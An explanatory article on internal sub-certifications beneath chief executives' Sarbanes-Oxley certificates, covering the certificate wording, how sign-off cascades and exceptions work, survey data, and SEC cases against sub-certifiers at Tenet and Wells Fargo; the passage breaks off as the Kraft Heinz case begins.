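# Sub-certification: the internal sign-offs beneath a chief executive's certificate

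## What is a sub-certification, and why do chief executives ask for them?

A sub-certification is a signed internal statement in which a manager confirms that the information in their area is accurate or complete, or that the controls there are working. The practice is found mainly in US public companies and dates from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron, Tyco and WorldCom. The Act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to each personally certify the company's quarterly and annual reports. Many of them now ask the managers below them to sign first.

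Suppose a chief executive runs a company with 50,000 employees in thirty countries. Within about six weeks of the end of a quarter, the company has to file its report, and she has to sign that, as far as she knows, nothing important in it is false or missing. She can read the draft closely, but she can't count the stock in every warehouse or recheck every subsidiary's invoices. Most of what she knows about such things has reached her through several other people. So before signing, she asks the head of each division for a signed statement about that division, and the division heads often ask the same of their own managers. She and the chief financial officer, who sign the external certificate, are called the certifying officers. The managers who sign the internal statements are sub-certifiers, and the chain of statements is called a cascade because each level relies on the one below.

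### What the two officers sign

The main document is the Section 302 certificate, named after the section of the Act behind it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US securities markets, fixed its wording in August 2002. Officers may not change a word of it, and they may not have someone else sign under a power of attorney. Fine, Goldstein and colleagues (2002), in *SEC Issues Final Rules Certification and Disclosure Controls and Procedures*, a law firm's alert to clients, reproduce the original text. It had six paragraphs, in which each officer stated, in substance:

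1. I have reviewed this report.
2. Based on my knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact (one that would matter to an investor) and leaves out no material fact that readers need in order not to be misled.
3. Based on my knowledge, the financial statements and other financial information fairly present the company's condition, results and cash flows in all material respects.
4. The other certifying officers and I are responsible for the company's disclosure controls. We have designed them so that material information reaches us, we have evaluated them within the 90 days before filing, and we have put our conclusions in the report.
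5. We have told the outside auditors and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies in the internal controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in those controls.
6. We have indicated in the report whether the internal controls changed significantly after our evaluation.

The third paragraph came from Congress and was not in the certificate the SEC had proposed in June 2002. The SEC took it to mean that following generally accepted accounting principles is not enough. A company can apply each accounting rule correctly and still give investors a misleading picture, and an officer who knows the picture is misleading should not sign.

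The second and third paragraphs include the words "based on my knowledge", but the fourth does not. An officer who honestly did not know that a subsidiary's figure was false can therefore defend what she certified in paragraphs two and three, but she may then have to explain why the controls she says she designed did not alert her.

The SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003) later added references to internal control over financial reporting, meaning the checks that keep the accounts reliable, to the certificate's wording. It also made the certificate an exhibit to the company's periodic report, along with a second certificate that the officers sign under Section 906 of the Act.

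That second certificate is shorter, and Congress put it in the criminal code. The U.S. Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* requires the two officers to state that the report "fully complies" with the periodic reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and fairly presents the company's financial condition and results. The statement doesn't cover controls, and it isn't qualified by "based on my knowledge". The penalties, however, apply only to an officer who certifies while knowing that the report falls short. That officer faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. If the officer does so wilfully, the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years.

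In August 2002, another law firm's note, Faegre Drinker's *CEOs and CFOs Required to Certify SEC Reports*, mentioned speculation that the SEC might combine the two certificates, but officers still sign both. The SEC can bring a civil action against an officer who signs a false Section 302 certificate, and investors can also sue if there is fraud. Federal prosecutors handle false Section 906 certificates.

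A company that files three quarterly reports and an annual one goes through this process four times a year. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), proposed in May, would let companies replace the three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report. The certification requirements would carry over to the new form, so officers of companies that chose this option would sign twice a year. In late November 2026, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) still described the change as a proposal.

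### What the SEC asked for, and what it left open

The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), the release that put Section 302 into effect, introduced the term "disclosure controls" for the procedures a company uses to record, process and report on time the information it must disclose. These include procedures for getting that information to the certifying officers early enough for them to decide what to do about it.

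Internal controls, the older term, cover financial reporting and the safekeeping of assets. Disclosure controls also cover non-financial information. Suppose a plant manager hears, in the last week of the quarter, that a regulator intends to close the plant. There may be nothing to enter in the ledger yet, so the accounting controls could all be working properly. But if the news doesn't leave the plant, the disclosure controls have failed. The SEC drew the distinction because it believed Congress wanted senior officers to answer for non-financial information too.

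The SEC wrote surprisingly little about the officers' own review. It described the work of certifying as "reading and thinking critically about each quarterly and annual report", and estimated that this would add five hours of work for a foreign company's annual report. That figure comes from an estimate of paperwork burden and sets no standard of care, but it suggests the SEC had in mind careful reading by a well-informed person, not an audit of the company.

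Otherwise, the SEC declined to require "any particular procedures" and expected each company to develop a process that suited its business. Its only recommendation was to create a disclosure committee, a group of managers who consider whether information is material and determine what the company must disclose. The committee reports to the certifying officers. Fine and colleagues suggested appointing the controller, the general counsel, the chief risk officer, the head of investor relations and people from the business units.

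The same lawyers outlined a possible first round. The chief executive and chief financial officer would send a memo to the committee and to everyone directly involved in preparing the report. Each recipient would review the draft and recheck how they had gathered and verified the information in it. Everyone would then meet to go through the filing and ask questions about matters such as reserves, revenue recognition and off-balance-sheet items. After that, the two officers would meet the outside accountants and the audit committee. Nobody below the two officers signs anything in this plan, which relies instead on people having to answer questions in front of colleagues.

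In *One More Anniversary*, a securities lawyer's look back at the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Lynn (2022) notes that neither the Act nor the SEC's rules require sub-certifications, and that the SEC has never given substantive guidance on them. *SOX 302 Certifications* (Zito, 2020), first published in the New York Law Journal in 2007, calls them "the creature of attorneys, accountants and consultants" and describes a niche industry that profits from executives' fear of lawsuits.

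Salesmanship was not the only reason for sub-certifications, though. In the certificate's original fourth paragraph, the officers certified that they had designed controls to ensure that material information "is made known to us by others". Anyone who later challenges the certificate will want to know who those others were and what they said. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, written while companies were still getting used to the certificates, advised officers to have a basis for believing each statement in the report, and to ask who had verified it and whether anything was missing. The head of a small firm might answer from memory, but the head of a company of 50,000 people needs a list of names, and asking the people on it to sign is a natural next step.

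### Negligence, recklessness and knowledge

The consequences for an officer who signs a false certificate depend largely on the officer's state of mind. An example is a chief executive who signs a report that includes sales one division booked but never made.

If she skimmed a page that a careful officer would have questioned, she was negligent, meaning that she failed to take reasonable care. If she saw the division's revenue double while its cash receipts fell, thought it odd, and signed without asking, her conduct begins to look reckless. The line between the two is hard to draw in the abstract. Zito describes a 2006 case, Garfield v. NDC Health, in which a federal appeals court said that a signer is severely reckless if, because of glaring accounting irregularities or other red flags, she "had reason to know, or should have suspected" that the statements were materially wrong. A red flag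 is a warning sign that should make a signer inquire before relying on someone else's word. If the controller had told her outright that the sales were fictitious, she had knowledge.

Different laws require different levels of fault. US securities fraud requires scienter, which means intent to deceive or, in most courts, a severe form of recklessness. Negligence is not enough. The Garfield court refused to treat a wrong certificate alone as proof of scienter, because every accounting error at a public company would then support a fraud claim. The crime under Section 906 requires knowledge, a higher level of fault than recklessness.

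Section 302 is less clear. Zito reads it as implying strict liability, meaning liability without fault. But Zito also reviewed the SEC's first five years of cases and concluded that the agency had little interest in certificates that were merely inaccurate. The cases it brought involved fraud or serious accounting irregularities.

### Two reasons for asking, and an early warning

Companies had two reasons for collecting sub-certifications from the start, and they do not sit together as easily as the early advice implied.

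One reason chief executives ask for sub-certifications is to get information. A manager who has to sign may check something again or write down a problem. A written reservation like this, given in place of a clean statement, is called an exception. FindLaw thought that sub-certifications could strengthen a culture of good controls and accurate disclosure if a company used them within a disciplined process. Compliance Week, a trade publication, reported that many companies were adopting them to build a "culture of compliance".

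The other reason is to protect the chief executive. Compliance Week also wrote that the signatures let chief executives "breathe a little easier". Lynn explains that to convict under Section 906, prosecutors must prove that the officer knew the report was deficient, which is harder if the managers responsible had all told her in writing that it was sound. How far a civil court will accept such reliance is a separate question, and Zito doubted that an officer could escape Section 302 liability after a restatement just by pointing to subordinates' signatures.

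The two purposes, protecting the officer and informing her, favour different answers. Clean statements protect her. Exceptions give her a warning she can act on, as intended, but once she has that warning in writing, she can no longer say that she had no reason to suspect anything. An officer who wants the forms mainly for protection therefore has some reason to prefer them clean, and the managers who fill them in can probably tell.

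The two purposes do not always conflict. FindLaw suggested that sub-certifications may be more useful when managers affirm specific facts instead of general conclusions, and Lynn considers specific ones better evidence in the officer's defence. A warehouse manager who signs that she counted the stock on the last day of the quarter and matched it to the ledger gives the chief executive both information and protection, while a signed statement that "all information from my area is accurate" may provide neither.

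Congress wanted the buck to stop with the two certifying officers, so that they could not later plead ignorance of their own company. FindLaw also warned that once others sign too, the buck may stop somewhere else, or it may be "that no one knows where it stops". For example, the chief executive may rely on the division head, who relies on the finance manager, who relies on a figure from a system somebody else certified, and each of them has a signature to point to. Twenty years after the Act, Lynn still lists the complaint that chief executives use sub-certifications to pass responsibility to subordinates, and still asks companies whether their signers do the necessary work or treat the form as a formality.

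Sub-certification may lead managers to check numbers or report problems that would otherwise have been missed, which improves the report investors read. Or it may only spread blame, so that the same report goes out with the same errors and more people are answerable for it. The signed forms can look identical in both cases. An outside auditor of an AI developer has the same problem with release sign-offs, the recorded approvals under which a company deploys a new model. The auditor can see that people signed but has to find out what they did before signing.

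## How does a cascade work from the first signature to the last?

Companies design their own cascades, but the outline is usually the same. In the six weeks or so between the end of the quarter and the filing, someone at head office sends a form to a list of managers, collects their answers, follows up any exceptions, and passes the results to the disclosure committee, the audit committee and the two certifying officers.

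An invented case shows where a doubt can get lost on the way to the chief executive. Marian Kemp is the controller, or head accountant, of the pumps division of a listed manufacturer whose quarter ends on 31 March. On 29 March the division books a $4 million sale to a distributor, which takes it just past its sales target. Two weeks later Kemp reads an email in which the distributor's buyer mentions "the returns arrangement" to the division's sales manager. The contract on file doesn't include one. If the distributor can return unsold pumps, some or all of the $4 million may not belong in the quarter's revenue. Kemp doesn't know whether it can, and the chief executive will sign in less than four weeks.

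EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) is the fullest recent account of what companies do at each step. It reports a survey conducted in November and December 2025 by the accounting firm and the Society for Corporate Governance, an association of corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers. Of the 102 companies that responded, 92% said that at least one employee sub-certifies every quarter.

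The companies described their own procedures, and nobody checked the descriptions against signed forms. The survey did not test whether some ways of running a cascade lead to more accurate reports than others. The companies were Society members that chose to take part, so sub-certification is probably less common among listed companies in general. EY sells advice on the subject, which is a reason to trust its percentages more than its recommendations. The published percentages mostly combine very large companies with small ones, but members can request the results by size and industry, according to the Society's notice of the report, *SOX Sub-Certification Practices & Considerations* (Morrison, 2026).

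### Choosing the signers

The corporate controller or chief accounting officer runs the process at 57% of the companies, and the corporate secretary at 22%. Half of the companies have between 11 and 30 signers, and a quarter have more than 50.

Most signers are senior. Top executives other than the two certifying officers sign at 71% of companies and senior vice presidents at 66%, but only 20% of companies ask directors (the rank below vice president, not board members) and 9% ask managers. Half also ask "control owners", the people responsible for particular internal checks. The typical cascade therefore covers only a few dozen people near the top of the company, and probably leaves out people such as the warehouse manager who counted the stock.

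Finance and accounting staff sign at 96% of companies, legal staff at 83% and heads of business units at 81%. Divisional finance chiefs and others in posts like Kemp's sign at 67%, and sales staff at only 18%.

That last figure matters in the pump case because the sales manager is the only person in the company who knows what he promised the distributor, and most companies would not ask him to sign anything. If Kemp had not happened to see the email, she and the division's president could both have signed in good faith without knowing about the promise.

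The Society had asked some of the same questions before. Morrison (2018), in *Benchmarking*, reported the answers of about 100 member companies, and a few of them are close enough to the newer ones to compare:

| Share of companies with | Reported January 2018 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 20 signers | 24% | 31% |
| 21 to 30 signers | 18.5% | 19% |
| More than 50 signers | 19% | 25% |
| One form for every signer | just over 48% | 68% |
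| Three to five different forms | 17.5% | about 5% |

With samples this small, differences of six or seven points in the number of signers could easily be chance. The move towards a single form is less likely to be chance, though different companies may have answered and the questions may have been worded differently. Ervine (2026) notes in *Sub-Certifications Are a Common Practice with Significant Variation* that the 68% is a share of the companies that use sub-certifications. The 5% is an estimate based on the 32% of these companies that vary their forms and the 17% of that group that have three to five versions.

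If companies really are moving to a single form, they are going against lawyers' advice. In the early years of the Act, FindLaw advised companies to fit each form to the signer's knowledge and responsibilities and to the company's business. A company regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, for instance, might need different statements from a defence contractor. BCLP's *Is it time to take a fresh look at disclosure controls* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, still recommends tailoring. The survey had no question about why companies use one form, but a single form is easier to send out and count, and 57% of companies now run the process through software.

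### What the form says

About 79% of companies send the form out after the quarter has ended. Most want it back within two weeks, and many within one. According to EY, sending it late lets signers consider problems that came up while the accountants were closing the books, and events just after the quarter.

Kemp's form arrives on 14 April and is due on 24 April. She may have had little instruction in how to complete it. About 44% of companies give new signers a one-to-one briefing, a similar share have no formal induction, and only 3% require regular training.

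The wording of the sub-certificate determines what a manager must do if she has a doubt. Some companies borrow the language of the Section 302 certificate and ask her to vouch, based on her knowledge, for the whole report. Morrison found in 2018 that people in some roles commonly certified the entire report, while others certified only their own area.

Kemp could probably sign the whole-report version without lying or mentioning the sale, because of the words "knowledge" and "material". She doesn't know that the sale is wrong, and she doesn't know whether $4 million is material to a company many times the size of her division. FindLaw notes that under SEC staff guidance a fairly small amount can be material because of its circumstances, and a sale that lets the company meet its published forecast would be an obvious candidate. But Kemp can't see the other divisions' figures, so she is badly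 placed to judge.

This wording does have the advantage of covering the whole report, including what a signer knows about other divisions. If Kemp had heard over lunch that another division was about to lose its largest customer, a statement about pumps alone would not cover it.

The more usual advice is to ask managers about their own area. The University of Missouri System's *Campus Financial Sub-Certification* is a public example, though it comes from a university rather than a listed company. In its first statement, which begins "Within the areas for which I am responsible", the signer certifies that the accounting records properly reflect all transactions, agreements and amounts. The statement does not include the phrase "based on my knowledge" or the word "material". The form lists questions beside it for the signer to work through, including whether the transactions are in the proper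 accounting periods.

Kemp would find that much harder to sign, because the revenue entry is hers and she has reason to think it may be in the wrong period. This wording is weak where one person's area meets another's. Kemp might reason that she is responsible for recording sales correctly from the contracts she receives, and that what the sales manager tells customers is the sales department's business. If the sales manager had to sign too, he might reason that he is responsible for selling pumps and that revenue recognition is a matter for accountants. Both statements would be defensible, but neither would cover the side agreement.

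A form can also require specific facts. A statement that would catch this sale might read: "I have asked every sales manager in my division whether any customer may return goods on terms outside the signed contract, and I attach their answers." Kemp can't truthfully sign that without asking the question, and the sales manager has to give a written answer that he may later have to defend.

The US Postal Service uses a simple cascade. Under USPS's *2-42.2 Quarterly Certifications*, managers of purchasing organisations certify every quarter that they have filed all necessary reports with the Disclosure Committee on time. The vice president for supply management then reviews the certifications and certifies in turn. Anyone can check the managers' statement against a list of reports and dates, but it covers only whether the reports arrived, so a manager could sign it truthfully even if the reports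 were full of mistakes.

A form that asks about named facts also covers only those its drafter thought of. The Missouri form asks signers to disclose guarantees "whether written or oral", presumably because oral ones are easy to leave out of the records. But a returns promise might not count as a guarantee, and several of the form's statements cover only matters "of which I am aware", so a manager who hasn't looked has nothing to disclose. BCLP suggests that companies ask afresh about each item the report must disclose, instead of marking up last year's form. That helps more with new kinds of problems than with old problems in places nobody has thought to ask about.

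Judging by the survey, most forms lean towards general statements. At 85% of companies the form asks signers to acknowledge that they have complied with the internal controls in their area, and at 82% with the relevant rules and regulations. Questions that might reveal a particular problem are less common. The form asks about events after the balance-sheet date at 58% of companies, and about undisclosed issues with suppliers, customers or partners at 49%. So at about half of the companies Kemp would find a question that plainly fits her email, while at the others she would have to decide for herself that a general statement about controls covers it.

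The best form seems to combine a short statement about the signer's own area, a few specific facts chosen for the risks of that job, and an open question about anything else the signer has heard. More than half of the companies that vary their forms do something similar, adding a few tailored questions to a general form. The case for specific wording rests on lawyers' experience and reasoning like the above. Neither survey reported whether companies with specific forms find more errors.

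### Writing down an exception

Kemp would naturally ring the sales manager first. He tells her that the buyer meant the ordinary warranty, and that nobody has agreed to take back unsold pumps. She may believe him, and he may be right, but he also has the most to lose from a different answer. If she signs a clean form after that call, the company has no record that there was ever a question. This is probably the easiest place in the cascade for a doubt to go unrecorded, because Kemp asked and got an answer, and nobody did anything that looks like concealment.

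If she instead writes an exception that says only "Possible issue with a distributor sale", a reader could easily let it pass without checking. It is more useful if she gives the customer, the amount and the date, attaches the email, reports what the sales manager said, and states that she has seen nothing from the distributor to confirm it, so that the reader knows what to check next.

At 54% of the surveyed companies, the finance or accounting department vets concerns, often with the legal or compliance department, and some companies involve the disclosure committee or internal audit. Another 30% are in a group that EY labels as having no formal process "or Other", though EY's text gives the share with no formal vetting process as about a third. At those companies, Kemp's exception goes to whoever is collecting the forms. That is often the corporate controller's office, which is also trying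 to finish the accounts and would have to reopen them if she was right.

UC Santa Barbara has published a more definite procedure for the letters that its deans and department heads sign when the university closes its books. If a dean signs with an exception, the campus controller and the vice chancellor of administration must work out how it affects the closing process, the ledger and the disclosures in the financial statements. They talk to the dean to make sure they understand the problem, then decide whether to widen the audit work in that area. Department staff, the controller's staff, internal auditors or the external auditor may do the extra work.

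In the pumps case, this would give Kemp two named people who must reach a decision, and a chance to explain herself in conversation. It would not guarantee a good inquiry, which depends heavily on who does the extra work. The pumps division's own staff might only call the sales manager again. A letter asking the distributor to confirm the terms of sale would settle much more.

EY reports that experience with exceptions like Kemp's was mixed, and that many respondents said their process had never identified a concern or had done so only infrequently. One said that formal concerns are not frequent, but that the process can lead to follow-up conversations and suggested edits to the draft. A low count is hard to interpret. Managers may have already raised their problems while closing the books, leaving nothing to write on the form. They may have signed despite their doubts, as Kemp nearly did,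 or there may have been few problems to report. A survey of the people who run the process can't distinguish between these explanations.

The timing of the form affects what anyone can do about an exception. *From SOX Burden to Strategic Value*, written by Strano of Deloitte and sponsored by the firm, argues that inconsistent sub-certifications and informal handoffs push the pressure to the end of the cycle, when little time is left. It recommends making certification "a process, not an event", with checkpoints during the quarter at which a steering group looks for exceptions. EY's defence of late forms is also reasonable, because a form that Kemp signed in March would not have covered the email. A company could do both by inviting managers to report doubts whenever they arise and collecting signatures at the end. Kemp could then have reported the email on the day she read it, about two weeks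 before her form was due.

### Late forms and refusals

Kemp might also do nothing. On 24 April her form is missing, along with four others. Two of the other signers are on holiday, one forgot, and one is waiting for a figure from the tax department. Kemp doesn't want to sign, but head office can't tell from a missing form that her reason is different.

When a form is late, 74% of companies follow up informally with the signer, while 14% automatically escalate it to the next level of management. A friendly reminder works well for someone who forgot. It may not suit Kemp, particularly if it comes from a junior colleague who needs five more forms to complete a spreadsheet, because she can end the reminders by ticking the box. Asking whether something is stopping her from signing would take no longer and might prompt her to mention the email.

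An outright refusal is harder to overlook, but companies may have no plan for it. Lynn's *One More Anniversary* includes how to handle a refusal among the questions that companies should ask about their process. At UC Santa Barbara, when a dean refuses to sign, the controller and the vice chancellor must presume that something is wrong throughout that dean's unit, and someone should tell the chancellor, who heads the campus. The two officials still discuss the refusal with the dean and may conclude that no more audit work is necessary.

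The presumption makes sense because a refusal contains little information. Kemp's written exception would identify one sale. If she declines to sign, head office can't tell whether she is worried about $4 million or the whole division. A company should therefore make exceptions easy to write, so that people with one specific doubt don't have to choose between signing a clean form and refusing to sign.

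Refusing can also cost someone their job. Compliance Week described Welch v. Cardinal Bankshares, the first whistleblower case under Sarbanes-Oxley to reach a decision on the merits. A listed bank dismissed its chief financial officer shortly after he complained of improprieties in its financial statements, which he refused to certify. The bank blamed his performance. He won at first, partly because the bank had not documented the alleged shortcomings. *Whistleblowing CFO Still Fired* (Fuchs, 2008) reported that an appeals court ruled against him in August 2008 because he had not proved that he reasonably believed the accounting broke the law.

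He was a certifying officer, not a sub-certifier, and a chief financial officer's quarrel with his bank is very different from a division controller's worry about one email. But Kemp has only a question, so she would find it hard to show even a reasonable belief that anything unlawful had happened. Signing a statement that she believed to be false could itself bring legal trouble, so the exception is usually safer for someone in her position, provided that the company treats it as an ordinary part of the form.

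### What reaches the committees

Kemp, the division's controller, sends in her exception on 24 April. The division's president signs next, for the division as a whole. If he has seen what she wrote, he can repeat it on his own form or say why he disagrees. If he sees only that she has returned her form, he may sign his own without noting any exception, leaving head office with two conflicting statements about the same division. The company will notice the conflict if it compares the two forms, but not if it only counts how many were returned.

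The disclosure committee should hear about the sale next. PwC's *Disclosure committee essentials* (2026), another accounting firm's guide, says the committee typically deals with issues from the sub-certification process alongside ordinary accounting and business matters. In EY's survey, 38% of companies give the committee a formal summary or detailed compilation of the results, while 44% run the two processes separately. At 26% of companies the forms don't have to be in before the committee meets, and another 16% say the two timetables are unrelated. So the committee could meet on 30 April, discuss the revenue section of the draft and approve it without knowing about Kemp's exception, which would be in a different system.

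Even when a summary reaches the committee, it has to be short. Kemp's half-page with an email attached may become "pumps division: revenue query, discussed with sales, resolved". That could all be accurate, yet the committee would not learn that the only evidence was the sales manager's word. The person writing the summary has probably decided in good faith that the matter is closed. The committee could guard against this by asking for the original text of every exception, which would add little work if exceptions are as rare as companies say.

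The audit committee hears less. It receives some report on the sub-certifications at 62% of companies. The most common forms are a report of only the unusual results that management thinks may need discussion (29%) and a high-level spoken account (27%). Only 12% put a written summary in the committee's papers. Kemp's sale would come up only if someone in management considered it unusual enough to mention. PwC suggests that the audit committee could also ask about "close calls", meaning matters that the disclosure committee debated and decided not to disclose. That question would bring up the sale only if the disclosure committee had debated it. PwC also recommends minutes that list the significant matters discussed, and says the external auditor may sit in on meetings to see how the control operates.

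The legal advice on written records is more guarded. BCLP recommends documenting the disclosure committee's meetings, keeping a file of support for each statement in the report, and minuting the officers' discussion with the audit committee. But it also tells companies to consider "whether and/or how" to record the resolution of red flags, since the other side in a lawsuit can obtain emails, even deleted ones. A company that takes this caution too far will have detailed records of what went smoothly and very little about problems such as the pumps.

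### The last two signatures

According to BCLP, the chief executive and chief financial officer should review the report before they sign and meet both committees to go over the steps taken, the issues that arose and how they were resolved. According to a practitioner's post on the First Reference blog, most chief executives and chief financial officers used to sign their quarterly certificates without rigorously examining internal controls. The post recommends some testing of controls every quarter to support the certificate. For the pumps, that could mean confirming the terms of a few large sales from the last week of March with the customers, which might expose the returns arrangement even if Kemp had never written it down.

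Facts can also change between signing and filing. Suppose the sale did look settled in April, but on 4 May the distributor asks to return half the pumps. Kemp signed ten days earlier, and what she signed may have been accurate then. BCLP therefore advises companies to confirm, after the inquiries and before filing, that nothing material has changed. An email to each signer the day before filing would be enough, if it asks for a reply and the company doesn't treat silence as a yes.

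Kemp and the division's president could each write an exception, but the certifying officers can't add "except for the pumps sale" to the fixed wording of the Section 302 certificate. If the exception reaches the chief executive on 7 May with the distributor's confirmation attached, she can have the accounts corrected or delay the filing until someone has worked out how much of the $4 million to remove. If she is told only that it has been "resolved", she will sign on 8 May.

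## What happens to a manager who signs a false sub-certification?

Suppose Kemp signs a clean form on 24 April, the chief executive signs on 8 May, and it later emerges that the distributor could return every pump. The chief executive's Section 302 certificate was wrong, but Kemp has not broken Section 302, because it applies only to the two certifying officers. In 2007, Zito looked for a case where the SEC had treated an inaccurate sub-certification as a violation of that section, and found none.

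Kemp could still face serious penalties under other securities laws, which prohibit deceiving investors, falsifying a company's books, misleading its auditors or helping the company file a false report. The SEC has used all of these laws against people who signed sub-certifications.

| Provision | What it forbids | Fault required | Used against sub-certifiers at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 | Deceiving people who buy or sell securities | Scienter | Tenet, Wells Fargo |
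| Section 17(a)(2) and (3) | Gaining money or property through a misstatement, or misleading buyers through a course of business, when securities are on offer | Negligence | Tenet, Wells Fargo, Kraft Heinz |
| Rule 13b2-1 | Falsifying the company's books, or causing someone else to | None stated | Tenet, Kraft Heinz |
| Rule 13b2-2 | An officer or director giving an auditor materially false information | None stated | Kraft Heinz |
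| Aiding and abetting | Giving the company substantial help in filing a false report | Knowledge or recklessness | Tenet, Wells Fargo |

The fraud provisions probably wouldn't fit Kemp's case well. She had a worrying email and a denial from the sales manager, and unless she suspected he was lying, scienter would be hard to prove. Negligence would be easier to prove, but Section 17(a) applies only when someone offers or sells securities, so the SEC would need to find something like a bond issue in the same period. The auditor rule covers officers and directors, and a division's controller may not count as either. Kemp should probably worry most about the rule on falsified books, because it covers any person and her own office recorded the sale.

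The people the SEC charged in the three cases below were far more senior than Kemp. Most of the facts are the SEC's allegations, which no court tested at trial.

### Tenet Healthcare

In 2002 Tenet was the second-largest listed healthcare company in the United States. Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people, paid hospitals mostly fixed fees, with supplements called outlier payments for exceptionally sick patients. Medicare calculated these supplements from a hospital's list prices, which it scaled down using the ratio of costs to list prices in the hospital's last audited cost report, typically two to four years old. A hospital that raised its list prices sharply would therefore appear, for a few years, to be treating much more expensive patients.

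Tenet's management noticed this in 1999, the SEC alleged, and worked out how far prices had to rise for the company to reach its earnings target. By June 2002, one of its California hospitals was charging about $240 for a sterile towel that cost 74 cents. Outlier revenue grew from about $231 million in the 1999 financial year to $758 million in 2002, when it made up about 41% of earnings per share from operations. This growth could not last, because Medicare was trying to hold outlier payments to 5% or 6% of what it paid for inpatients nationally. Tenet's reports to investors attributed the company's growth to other causes.

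Tenet set up a disclosure committee that summer, as Congress was completing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The committee met on 22 July to review the annual report, and its members learned that their assurances were part of the "foundation necessary" for the two officers' certificates. Chief operating officer Thomas Mackey, general counsel Christi Sulzbach and chief accounting officer Raymond Mathiasen each said that the report was accurate and left out nothing material. On 14 August they signed sub-certifications saying the same, and in October they repeated both the assurances and the sub-certifications for the next quarterly report.

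According to the SEC, all three knew about the outlier money. Mackey had designed the strategy. Mathiasen had written in March that "a significant amount of our revenue" now came from outlier payments and similar payments from private insurers. Sulzbach did not set prices, but managers had brought her their doubts about the strategy's legality since 1999. Early in 2002, one of them gave her a binder showing that outliers made up 26.9% of Tenet's Medicare inpatient revenue so far that year. She marked it as privileged, a label lawyers use for documents they may be entitled to withhold from a court. On 16 July 2002 she met worried employees, who asked her in writing whether the practice was legal and whether the board had approved it. At the disclosure committee six days later, none of the three mentioned the subject.

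Tenet's chief executive and its chief financial officer, David Dennis, relied partly on these assurances when they certified. Dennis can't have learned much from them, because he sat on the same committee and the SEC alleged that he had received the same sort of information about outliers, including Mathiasen's remark. The chief executive had joined a twenty- or thirty-minute discussion in February that touched on outlier revenue.

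In October 2002, an analyst at the investment bank UBS Warburg worked out what was happening, and shareholders lost more than $11 billion. In 2007 the SEC charged Dennis and the three sub-certifiers with fraud and with aiding Tenet's false filings. The company, Dennis and Mathiasen settled at once without admitting the allegations, according to the SEC's *Tenet Healthcare Corporation, David L. Dennis, Thomas B. Mackey, Christi R. Sulzbach* (2007). Mackey settled on the same terms two years later, according to the SEC's *Tenet Healthcare Corporation, et al* (2009). A court entered final judgment against Sulzbach in June 2009.

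Zito thought the sub-certifications in this case were "beside the point" because the executives were cooking the books, and the SEC would have charged them with fraud even if they had signed nothing. That seems right for Mackey but less clearly so for Sulzbach, since much of the case against her concerned what she left unsaid while reviewing the reports, and she had been asked about this directly during the sub-certification process. Zito also concluded that Sarbanes-Oxley had "failed miserably" at Tenet because its procedures prevented nothing. But Tenet had raised its prices for three years before anyone there signed a sub-certification, and the process had little chance of working when it depended on the people behind the strategy to report it.

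### Wells Fargo

Carrie Tolstedt ran Wells Fargo's Community Bank, the division that operated the branches and brought in more than half of the company's revenue. Wells Fargo told investors that its retail customers used about six of its products per household, a figure it called the cross-sell metric. The SEC's *Complaint* (2020) against Tolstedt alleged that heavy sales targets had led thousands of employees to sell products that customers did not need or had never agreed to, sometimes by forging signatures. The metric counted these accounts until the bank closed them, which could take four years for an unused debit card.

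Tolstedt signed nine sub-certifications between August 2014 and August 2016, one for each quarterly or annual report. In the first, she confirmed that, to her knowledge, neither the information from her own division nor the draft report as a whole contained a material misstatement or omission. She also acknowledged that the chief executive and chief financial officer were relying on her, and that she understood what counted as material.

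Before each signature, the division's controller sent her the draft with pointers to the passages about her business. She read those passages closely and asked questions. In July 2014 she wrote, "We need to watch how we use cross-sell." Unlike in the pumps example, the person who knew most about the subject saw the relevant passages before she signed.

The SEC alleged that she knew her division was firing more than 1,000 people a year for sales misconduct, and that her staff had told her the metric had stalled because old, unused accounts were dropping out of it. It said they produced a version in late 2015 that counted only accounts customers actively used, and that she presented it to John Stumpf, the chief executive, in January 2016. For the third quarter of 2015, that version lowered the metric from 6.13 products per household to 5.17. A month after that presentation, she sub-certified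 an annual report that still used the old method and gave a figure of 6.11.

Stumpf certified that annual report too, although he had seen the same comparison. The SEC (2020) found in its order against him that he had relied on sub-certifications from Tolstedt and others for five reports, starting with the second quarter of 2015. It called his reliance unreasonable because by then he had received warnings from directors and the bank's regulator, and the City of Los Angeles had filed a lawsuit. He settled without admitting or denying the findings.

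The SEC accused Tolstedt of fraud and of aiding the company's violations, and counted her sub-certifying as part of the deceit. She had also praised the metric to investors in person, so the case does not show whether the SEC would have sued over the forms alone. The SEC charged Stumpf too, but only under the negligence provisions of Section 17(a). It did not charge him under the certification rule itself, although he was a certifying officer with five wrong certificates. Stephanie Avakian, then the SEC's head of enforcement, said in 2020 that the agency would continue to hold responsible people who certify misleading statements "despite warnings to the contrary". The law firm blog Cooley PubCo took the two actions as a lesson for people who sign sub-certifications as well as for those who receive them.

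Tolstedt fought the case for two and a half years. The SEC's *Former Wells Fargo Senior Executive Carrie Tolstedt Agrees to Settle* (2023) announced that she would pay a total of about $4.9 million, again without admitting or denying the allegations. In November 2014 alone, she had sold Wells Fargo shares for more than $11.8 million, which was the sale price, not her profit.

### Kraft Heinz

The SEC accused Klaus Hofmann, a sub-certifier at the food company Kraft Heinz, of carelessness but did not allege fraudulent intent. Hofmann was the chief procurement officer, and his staff had annual targets for savings on supplies. After 2016, the easy savings from the merger of Kraft and Heinz were running out.

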